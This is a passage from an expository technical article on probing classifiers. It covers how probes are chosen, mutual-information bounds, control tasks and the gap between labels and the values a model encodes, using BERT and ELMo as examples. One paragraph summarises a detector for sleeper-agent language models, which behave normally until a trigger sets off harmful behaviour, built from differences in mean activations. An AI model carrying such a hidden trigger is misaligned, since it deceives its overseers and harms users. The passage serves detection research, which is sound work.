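# Choosing probe architectures and hyperparameters when measuring a property that cannot be observed directly

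## What does a probe measure, and why can its target not be observed?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal activations of another neural network, which they leave unchanged. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers use probes to learn what a network represents between input and output, which its answers alone often do not reveal. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s, in which classifiers learned to tell from a scan what a person was looking at. Machine learning researchers adopted it about a decade later. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers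 that take readings at many points inside a network. However, a thermometer maker can check a new instrument against a known temperature, while a researcher who builds a probe has no equivalent check.

### How researchers build a probe

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights the network learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are the network's activations. A language model keeps a separate list, or vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Its layers also mix information between tokens, so each token's vector comes to reflect the tokens around it.

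BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) studies it with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The verb must agree with the singular noun "boy", but the plural noun "keys" is closer to the verb and can mislead. To find out whether BERT keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher picks a layer and takes the vector at the masked position, which contains 768 numbers in the smaller published version of BERT. This vector is the representation, the input to the probe. The researcher collects such vectors for many sentences, each with the label "singular" or "plural", and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector while keeping BERT's weights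 fixed.

The simplest common design is the linear probe:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the representation, and W and b are the weights that the probe learns. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives one score for "singular" and one for "plural", and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using the predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy for a sentence is one bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if it gives 0.9. As Alain and Bengio point out, this optimisation is convex for a linear probe, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

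A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, puts at least one further layer in between:

p = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no weighted sum could pick out. For 768 inputs and two possible answers, a linear probe has 1,538 parameters, while an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units has about 197,000.

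A probe family is the set of functions that a probe may learn, such as all linear classifiers. Within a family, the researcher must still set the hyperparameters before training starts. These include the number and width of the hidden layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and the strength of any penalty on large weights. Researchers usually divide the labelled sentences into three sets. They fit each candidate's weights on the training set, then keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on the validation set. They save the test set for the end, so that the accuracy they report comes from sentences that influenced neither the weights nor the choice of probe. Canby and colleagues, like many others, selected their probes by validation accuracy in this way. All three sets contain labels, but none of them records which number BERT itself assigned to the subject.

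### The label and the encoded value

For the sentence about the boy and the keys, the label is "singular". An annotator or a grammatical rule assigns it from the sentence, without using BERT. The encoded value is the grammatical number that BERT represents for the subject, and it can be wrong. If BERT treats "keys" as the subject, it encodes "plural". Canby and colleagues state that when the purpose is to study the model, a probe should output the encoded value even if that value is incorrect. A probe's fidelity is how often its output agrees with the encoded value.

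The encoded value cannot be observed directly, even though all 768 numbers can be inspected, because none of them is labelled as the subject's grammatical number. Whether a pattern of activations stands for "plural" depends on how it arose and on what the later layers do with it. Researchers have to infer both, since they have no instrument for measuring the encoded value. They also have no agreed definition of it, because they disagree about what would make such an inference correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises a proposal by the philosopher Harding, which requires that the pattern carry information about the property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting. The paper accepts close relatives of the first two requirements but drops the third, on the ground that even a mostly inaccurate representation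 can support success within a particular domain.

Evidence suggests that labels and encoded values differ in practice. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word, for the number of the main verb. They chose sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, and separated those on which the LSTM preferred the correct verb from those on which it did not. On the sentences the LSTM got right, the probes' accuracy dipped only slightly at the intervening noun. On the others, accuracy between that noun and the verb fell below chance. A probe that guessed at random would score about 50%, so a score reliably below that means the probe mostly outputs the opposite of the label, as we would expect if the LSTM had stored the number of the wrong noun. Giulianelli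 and colleagues conclude that the network did store the number wrongly, and that the error began as early as the subject. Their test sets were small (50 to 100 sentences in a companion experiment), so the size of the drop deserves less weight than its direction.

The probe scored poorly against the labels on those sentences, but it may have accurately measured what the LSTM represented.

### Three things a probe may be meant to measure

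*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how probing came into dispute. The earliest studies it describes, from 2015 and 2016, trained classifiers on word vectors and on the internal states of translation systems to make these opaque vectors easier to understand. Researchers took high accuracy as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, and sometimes as a sign of how the network performed its task, often without defining these words. From about 2019, critics objected that high accuracy might reflect the abilities of the probe more than the contents of the network, and that a network need not use what a probe finds. Some researchers responded by recommending linear probes, while others argued for the most complex probe available. Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three different quantities.

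One possible target is the amount of information about the label that the representation holds, however hard it is to extract. In information theory, this is called mutual information. It can never increase from layer to layer, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and so can lose information about the subject's number but cannot add any. The input sentence already contains the word "boy", which is enough to determine the subject's number. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina" because a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, although the retina does not recognise objects. Stanford NLP's 2019 explainer *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes the same point with a camera, which has not learned to classify images just because a network trained on its pictures can do so.

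Information can be easier to extract from deeper layers than from early ones. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between amount of information and ease of extraction with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as raw code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion quickly. They trained linear probes at successive points in ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand categories, and the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers could not have added information about the category, so the error fell because a linear classifier could extract more of the information already there. Any such result depends on what kind of classifier does the extracting. Many researchers prefer linear probes because they think a linear readout resembles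 the next stage of processing, but Ivanova and colleagues object that most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the resemblance can fail.

The remaining quantity is the encoded value, which is the value that the model itself represents or uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a general problem with probing, which is that it relies on information (activity that correlates with the state of the world) and not on use (the role this activity plays later in the system). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, says that probes can properly be used to establish that information is present, but not to claim that the model uses it. For example, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, trained a network to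 predict the suffixes of words and found that the information needed for the right answer was largely present in the network's state even when the network predicted a wrong suffix.

That looks like the reverse of what Giulianelli and colleagues saw, where the probes failed when the network did. The two networks may really have differed, with the one in the Basque study containing the right information but not using it, and the other encoding the wrong value. But the probes in the Basque study were MLPs with two hidden layers, and such a probe may compute the right answer itself from other information about the sentence.

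An invented version of the running example shows how all three quantities can differ within one vector. Suppose that only three activations (a, b and c) matter at the masked position, and that each is always +1 or −1. The activations a and b are left over from earlier processing of the words. They have the same sign when the subject is singular and opposite signs when it is plural. The later layers use only c to select the verb, with +1 leading to "locks" and −1 to "lock". In 99 sentences out of 100, c agrees with the label. In the sentence about the boy, however, the word "keys" has pushed c to −1, so the model writes "lock".

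The representation contains complete information about the label, since a and b together determine it. A linear probe cannot use them, because no weighted sum of a and b sorts their four combinations correctly. It learns to read c instead and reaches 99% accuracy. An MLP can learn to compare the signs of a and b, and it reaches 100%. For the boy with the keys, the MLP outputs "singular", which matches the label, while the linear probe outputs "plural". A researcher who selects by validation accuracy will keep the MLP, even though the linear probe describes the model correctly here.

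Linear probes are not necessarily the safer choice. If every vector and label stays the same but the later layers choose the verb by comparing a and b, leaving c unused, the two probes still score 99% and 100%, but the MLP is now the one with perfect fidelity.

### Why no reference probe exists

Labels let a researcher rank candidate probes by accuracy, but ranking them by fidelity would require knowing which values the model actually encodes, and nobody has that data. If a researcher had a reference probe known to report encoded values correctly, they could count how often each candidate agrees with it. Usually no such probe exists. Canby and colleagues start from this difficulty, since they too cannot directly inspect what value BERT encodes. To check whether certain edits to BERT's activations had changed the encoded number as intended, they trained separate "validation probes", which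 they also had to choose without a reference.

In their results, an MLP probe on BERT's final layer correctly predicted whether the subject was singular or plural in 99.4% of sentences. Using the same vector, BERT ranked the correct verb form higher in 98.62%. If both figures hold for the test set of about 305,000 sentences, the probe was right about the subject while BERT got the verb wrong in at least 2,000 of them. The accuracy figures are consistent with two explanations. BERT may have encoded the right grammatical number in those sentences but failed to use it, or it may have encoded the wrong one and the probe recovered the right one from something else in the vector.

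None of this matters to a researcher who only wants a probe to predict a labelled outcome. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. The researchers subtracted the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set, and used the resulting direction in activation space as the detector. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The target is whether the trigger is at work, which the experimenters knew for every test input. A detector that relies on a side effect of the trigger is still a good detector, as long as the side effect also occurs wherever people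 deploy it. Its accuracy on held-out labels measures what its users care about, so it makes sense to choose the most accurate candidate.

When a probe is meant to describe the model, its design can change the finding. *DirectProbe* (2021) lists the type of classifier, the optimiser and the random starting weights among the factors that affect what a probe reveals about a representation. Canby and colleagues found that MLP probes reached higher validation accuracy than linear ones in every layer of BERT, so the two types give different estimates of how well each layer encodes grammatical number. The problem remains in larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses trained probes of the same kind to judge edits to the activations of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, so its scores depend on those probes.

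## When is the most accurate probe the right one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against the common preference for linear probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They held that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. Their argument is sound if the aim is to measure how much information about the label a representation holds, and if "best-performing" means lowest cross-entropy, but it does not support choosing a probe by its accuracy.

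### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues assume that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. A reader can reject this assumption, but the paper's conclusions follow from it mathematically.

Let T be the label of a randomly drawn sentence and R its representation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation:

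H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the subjects are singular and half are plural, H(T) is exactly one bit. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty left for a reader who sees the vector and knows p(t|r), the true probability of each label given that vector. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody knows p(t|r), so nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe supplies an approximation, q(t|r). Its expected cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over all the sentences that the source might produce. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging both sides gives

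H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the probabilities q when the true ones are p. Suppose 80% of the sentences sharing some vector have singular subjects. The uncertainty at that vector is 0.72 bits. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 0.6 there needs 0.85 bits on average, and the additional 0.13 bits are the divergence.

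The divergence is never negative. The reason is that log₂ x never exceeds (x − 1)/ln 2. Putting q/p in place of x and averaging with the weights p gives at most (Σq − Σp)/ln 2, which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. So a probe's expected cross-entropy can never fall below H(T|R), and

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For a given representation, H(T) and H(T|R) are the same for every probe, so the bounds differ only because of the divergence. The probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy has the smallest divergence and gives the tightest bound, regardless of how many layers or parameters it has.

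Following their own advice, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate, with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). They kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy and reported its cross-entropy on the test set. For parts of speech in English, the entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The representation therefore holds at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, subject to sampling error.

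John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked in 2019 whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

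In their reading, a low cross-entropy can come either from high mutual information or from a low divergence, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. This is a valid warning about comparing layers. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits on one layer and 0.4 on another, the gap may reflect different amounts of information or only a better fit. However, a low divergence alone cannot produce a low expected cross-entropy. Whatever the probe learns, the vector must contain information about the label, because without it even a perfect probe would have a cross-entropy equal to the full label entropy, H(T).

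The entropy term H(T) matters when researchers compare properties instead of probes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives an example, given here with whole numbers. Let X be a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. One property of X is always 0. Another equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe can predict the first property with a cross-entropy of zero bits, although X carries no information about it. Even the best possible probe has a cross-entropy of one bit on the second property, but that property's entropy is 2.66 bits, so X carries 1.66 bits of information about it. Ranking the two properties by cross-entropy alone would wrongly put the constant first.

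### Why the bound favours cross-entropy over accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether the probe ranks the true label highest. Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the probe gives the true label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The probe with the highest accuracy therefore may not have the lowest cross-entropy.

Suppose two probes predict balanced binary labels. Probe C is right in 95% of cases. It gives the true label a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Probe D is right in 93% of cases and always gives its answer a probability of 0.93, so the true label gets 0.07 when D is wrong.

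| | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Bits per correct answer | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| Bits per wrong answer | 9.97 | 3.84 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Lower bound on I(T;R) | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of C's loss comes from a few very confident errors. D makes more errors, but its loss on each is much smaller. Someone selecting by accuracy would keep C and conclude that the representation holds at least 0.49 bits, even though D gives a lower bound of 0.63 bits.

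This does not mean that D separates singular from plural better. If we keep C's answers but set its confidence to 0.95 for every answer, its cross-entropy drops to 0.29 bits and it gives a better bound than D. Cross-entropy measures both how well a probe sorts the vectors and how well its confidence matches its success rate. A researcher who wants the tightest bound should adjust every candidate's confidence on held-out data before comparing them, or a better classifier may rank below a worse one that is less overconfident.

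Accuracy and cross-entropy often disagree in practice about which probe is best. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 hyperparameter settings. They scored each setting by how far the probe beat a randomised control, once in accuracy and once in cross-entropy. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.06 and 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With correlations this low, selecting by accuracy would usually give a different probe from selecting by cross-entropy, although Zhu and Rudzicz treat the figures as a strong benchmark for agreement between criteria. The evidence is indirect because most researchers choose probes by their raw scores, not by their differences from a control.

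Recent work still estimates conditional entropy using cross-entropy. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) does this to measure how well a representation tracks which features belong to which object. It compares linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes because the probe family limits how accurate the estimate can be.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

The bound holds for the expected cross-entropy, but researchers can only measure an average over a finite set of sentences. On the training set, a large enough probe can memorise the labels and reach a cross-entropy near zero even if they are random, which would suggest that the representation holds information it does not have. Held-out data removes this problem but leaves sampling error. C's average depends almost entirely on how many of its errors fall in the sample. On 100 validation sentences, C would make three or fewer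 errors about a quarter of the time, and its measured cross-entropy would then be 0.31 bits or less, below D's true value of 0.37.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) bound this error in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a probe's loss on a single case never exceeds F, then with probability 1 − δ its average loss over N fresh cases is within F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of the true cross-entropy. C's worst loss is about 10 bits, so with 1,000 test sentences and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.43 bits, three times the gap between C and D. With 305,000 sentences, roughly the size of Canby and colleagues' test set, the margin is about 0.02 bits. These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. The formula assumes that the test cases were not used to choose the probe.

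The main result of McAllester and Stratos is more pessimistic. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever distribution the data come from, then it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), however large the true value is. For any distribution with high mutual information, the proof constructs another with much less, and N samples would rarely tell the two apart. Because the bound has to be correct for the second distribution, the method must give a low figure for both.

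This ceiling hardly matters for the usual probing tasks. With 100,000 samples it is about 40 bits, while a singular or plural label carries at most one bit, and the part-of-speech labels in English had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The ceiling would matter for a target as rich as a whole sentence. McAllester and Stratos estimated, without a guarantee, that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55 bits of information.

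Another of their warnings, about estimating entropy, applies more widely. Unless the researcher has fixed the proportions of the labels, H(T) is itself an estimate, and the difference between two estimated entropies is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. The resulting error is small for labels with only a few values, because their H(T) is easy to estimate, but it may not be small for rare labels in a small corpus.

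Even if we measured the cross-entropy perfectly, we would not know how tight the bound is, because the divergence depends on p(t|r), which is unknown. D's 0.37 bits are compatible with a representation that determines the label completely. So although a good score can show that information is present, we cannot conclude from a poor score that it is absent.

Results from Pimentel and colleagues are evidence that this gap can be large. They compared BERT with fastText, a baseline that gives each word the same vector in every context (an example of what they call a control function). If each BERT vector identifies its word, it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages they studied, the best probe on BERT did worse. In Turkish, its loss was 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText. They attribute this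 to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited training data. Even after a search over 50 probes, the gap in Turkish must have been at least 0.13 bits larger for BERT, which is about as large as many of the differences between representations that researchers hope to detect.

### The objection from data processing

The most serious objection to this use of mutual information comes from the same paper that proposed it. It starts from the rule that processing cannot add information, which is known as the data-processing inequality. If S is the sentence and f is the network up to some layer, then

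I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Suppose also that f is reversible, so that no two sentences produce the same activations. We can then recover the sentence from the activations, and applying the inequality to this reverse step gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; f(S)). The two quantities are therefore equal, so every such layer holds exactly as much information about the subject's number, or any other property, as the original sentence.

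Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT is reversible in this sense. They reason that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) supports this assumption for language models that read text from left to right, as GPT-2 does but BERT does not. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) restates the result as a proof under certain conditions, all of which hold for GPT-2, and adds that the remaining difficulty is computing the inverse efficiently. The 2025 paper also cites a proof that a transformer (the type of network used in both BERT and GPT-2) is almost surely reversible when its weights are still random. By this measure, an untrained network therefore contains as much information about grammar as a trained one.

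The theorem applies to all the vectors in a layer together, but a single position can gain information as the layers mix tokens. Before any mixing, the vector at the masked position in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" reflects only the mask and its position, so it contains almost no information about the subject. After mixing, that one vector may identify the whole sentence, as Pimentel and colleagues assume. Mutual information would therefore detect when context reaches a position, but it could not rank the layers after that.

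If the layers a researcher compares all hold the same information, every difference between their cross-entropies is a difference in divergence, which is estimation error. A better probe makes these differences smaller, and a perfect one would remove them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations", and recommend that researchers define and measure ease of extraction instead.

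Some researchers still read probe scores as mutual information when they compare layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, trains logistic regression on each layer and treats its performance as an approximation to the mutual information between the layer and the label. It plots a form of AUC, which depends only on how the probe ranks cases and cannot be converted into bits. The results can usefully show that a linear classifier predicts the label better from some layers than from others, but not that those layers have higher mutual information with the label.

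The derivation still holds, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate of mutual information. The objection is that, for a reversible network, we know before training any probe that this mutual information is the same for every layer.

### The Bayesian reply

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trace the trouble to the idealised reader in the definition of mutual information, who already knows the true probabilities p(t|r). They replace this reader with an agent that starts with prior beliefs and learns from a given set of labelled examples, d. Their Bayesian mutual information is

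I_θ(R → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

Here H_θ(T | d) is the agent's cross-entropy when it predicts labels without seeing the representation, and H_θ(T | R, d) is its cross-entropy when it does see it. Both use the probabilities that the agent assigns, but average over the true distribution of labels and representations. The difference between them is the number of bits by which seeing the representation lowers the cross-entropy of an agent that has learned from exactly the examples in d.

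Pimentel and Cotterell use a counterexample to prove that the data-processing inequality fails for this quantity. An agent observes a count, and the probability of an outcome depends on how far the count is above or below its long-run average. The agent knows this rule but not the average. Subtracting the average from every count is reversible, so it adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it helps the agent, which no longer has to learn the average from data. A language model can likewise make a sentence more informative to an agent with a limited number of labels to learn from.

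Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose a label and a clue are independent coin flips, but the agent starts out believing that they match two times in three. It needs one bit per label without the clue and 1.085 bits with it, because it relies on a connection that does not exist. The information is therefore −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell applied the idea by drawing learning curves for probes with up to two layers, trained on samples that grew from a single example to a whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The prior made the agent's first predictions uniform, so every curve began at zero. They used the single most probable set of weights because an exact calculation over all possible weights was infeasible. In English, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, made parts of speech easier to extract than BERT or RoBERTa did. As the sample grew,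 random word vectors slowly approached the level of fastText, as we would expect if both identify the word and differ only in how much data a probe needs to use them. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two English words and data were scarce, the BERT-like models gave negative information because the probe overfitted their long vectors, while the fastText vectors still gave positive information.

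The framework fixes the main flaw in the 2020 argument, because representations that hold the same information can now receive different scores for a reason that matters to anyone who has to learn from them. It also explains results like the Turkish one, which had seemed contradictory, as an effect of limited data. However, the score depends on the agent. A different prior, probe family or sample size gives a different number, and a representation that scores higher than another with 100 examples may score lower with 100,000. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that with unlimited data the score converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and otherwise to usable information, the amount that can be extracted using only that probe family. The original objection therefore still applies when data is unlimited and the probe is flexible enough, because representations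 that hold the same information then receive the same score.

The Bayesian version also changes the advice on choosing a probe. In the 2020 argument, the architecture is a tool for estimating a quantity that exists independently of it. In the Bayesian version, the architecture and the prior are part of what the researcher measures, so having the lowest cross-entropy is no longer enough reason to choose a particular combination. The lowest cross-entropy shows which agent extracts the most information from a given sample, but a researcher may have good reasons to study a different agent.

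### Predicting labels and reporting encoded values

Canby and colleagues later used the 2020 argument to justify large validation probes, which were meant to measure what BERT encodes after an intervention. The derivation does not support this use. If T stood for the encoded value, the same steps would show that the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound on information about that value. But researchers cannot compute that cross-entropy, because they have only labels and don't know the encoded values. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that the model's own task plays no further part once they have extracted the vectors.

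In the invented model with three activations (a, b and c), an MLP that compares a and b can bring its cross-entropy close to zero, which proves that the vector holds the full bit. A linear probe that reads c with a confidence of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.08 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.92 bits on the mutual information. The MLP is the right choice for estimating mutual information, and choosing the most accurate probe here would give the same result.

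Only one of the two probes outputs encoded values, and which one depends on whether the later layers read c or compare a and b. A researcher can't use mutual information or cross-entropy to find out, because both depend only on how labels and vectors occur together. The scores would be the same in either case, even with unlimited labelled sentences and exact knowledge of p(t|r).

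## How can a probe predict the labels well and misreport the model?

A probe can predict held-out labels well and still misrepresent the model in four ways. It may learn the task itself. It may rely on another property that usually accompanies the one under study. It may output the correct label where the model encodes a wrong value. It may find a property that the model encodes but never uses. Most commonly used controls address only the first problem.

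### The probe learns the task itself

Stanford NLP explains the mechanism with a toy language. Its words have three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the network's encoding of part of speech does not distinguish R from S. If the network's vector for each word also identifies the word, a probe with enough labelled examples can memorise which words are R and which are S. This raises the probe's accuracy by adding a distinction that the network's encoding lacks.

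To measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the representations and the set of possible labels but made the labels meaningless. For parts of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus, meaning every distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random for each word type, with common labels more likely than rare ones.
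3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the context. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere.
4. Train a probe with the same architecture and hyperparameters to predict these labels from the same representations, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the control-task selectivity.

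The network cannot have learned the random labels during its own training. A probe can only predict them by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's label, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from the probe's training data. If the probe scores well on the random labels, it could have reached much of its score on the real labels the same way.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using about 40,000 annotated training sentences. The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and the "small" MLPs had 10. The "small" linear probe's weight matrix was restricted to rank 10, so it could use only ten directions in the vector.

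| Part-of-speech probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 40% dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
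| Linear, small | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, small | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, small | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All nine probes score within half a point of each other on the real labels, but their scores on the random labels differ by 30 points. A researcher who chooses by accuracy would keep the MLP with one hidden layer and dropout, which is one of the least selective probes. Even the linear probes memorise about two thirds of the random labels.

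Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it made the part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could also give accurate and selective probes, but only at certain strengths, and Hewitt and Liang found no rule for choosing the strength in advance. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, while stopping early made little difference.

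The trade-off is sharper on a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type follows one fixed rule, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which compares two words' vectors through a single matrix of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP tuned for selectivity is still sometimes the better choice, because the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

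Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, which may differ from what it did memorise. An MLP that can learn thousands of arbitrary labels may still have learned the real ones from a grammatical pattern in ELMo's activations. Low selectivity therefore casts doubt on a result but doesn't refute it. For more direct evidence, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten MLPs and ten linear probes. The MLPs more often mislabelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combined them, which would mean the probe itself made the distinction. This is a hypothesis, since nobody knows how ELMo encodes "Systems". The MLPs were also better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

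Belinkov notes that control tasks of this kind suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, trained probes on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that combines the vectors of many tokens scored 88.0%, and the same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, where guessing among four options gives about 25%. If each question received its own random label, a probe of any size would score near chance on new questions, because nothing it memorised would carry over. Such a control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it does not measure how much of the real score came from the probe's own learning.

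### Controls that change the representation

Researchers also often put a score in context by keeping the real labels and training the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that with all the available labels, probes on the best trained language models beat those on an untrained LSTM by only a few percentage points at tagging tasks. With fewer labels, the untrained network fell far behind. But probes on the untrained network identified neighbouring words better than probes on any trained model. A random network's vectors still contain information about the input words, so a probe with enough data can recover the words and learn the labels from them.

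The random baseline and the control task can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's basic word vectors. An MLP probe scored 97.1% on the LSTM's output and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that ELMo's second layer learned nothing about parts of speech from training. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer. Since words were harder to recognise in ELMo's second-layer vectors, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on that layer must have relied on something ELMo had learned.

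Recent papers still use randomly initialized models as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper shows that a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT with entirely random weights, and it proposes random networks as the null hypothesis that any probing result should beat. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) gives its random baseline the same number of trainable parameters as the trained model, so that only the source of the frozen weights differs.

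Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative to random labels. A control function c turns each vector into a simpler one, for example by identifying the word and returning its fastText vector. They define the gain as

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

The gain measures what the context contributes beyond the word itself. If a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech, the gain will be close to zero no matter how BERT represents parts of speech. The true gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality, but its estimate can be, as it was for parts of speech in Turkish. The estimates for BERT exceeded those for fastText in every language studied when the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, but by at most 12%.

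### Are the controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz claimed that control tasks and control functions are equivalent because their errors are identical apart from irrelevant terms. They restate selectivity as a difference in cross-entropy and split each cross-entropy into entropy, mutual information and divergence. Let C be the random label, and let D be the probe's average divergence in each condition. For a given representation,

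H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = I(T;R) + D(random labels) − D(real labels) + constant

H_q(T|c(R)) − H_q(T|R) = gain + D(simplified vectors) − D(real labels)

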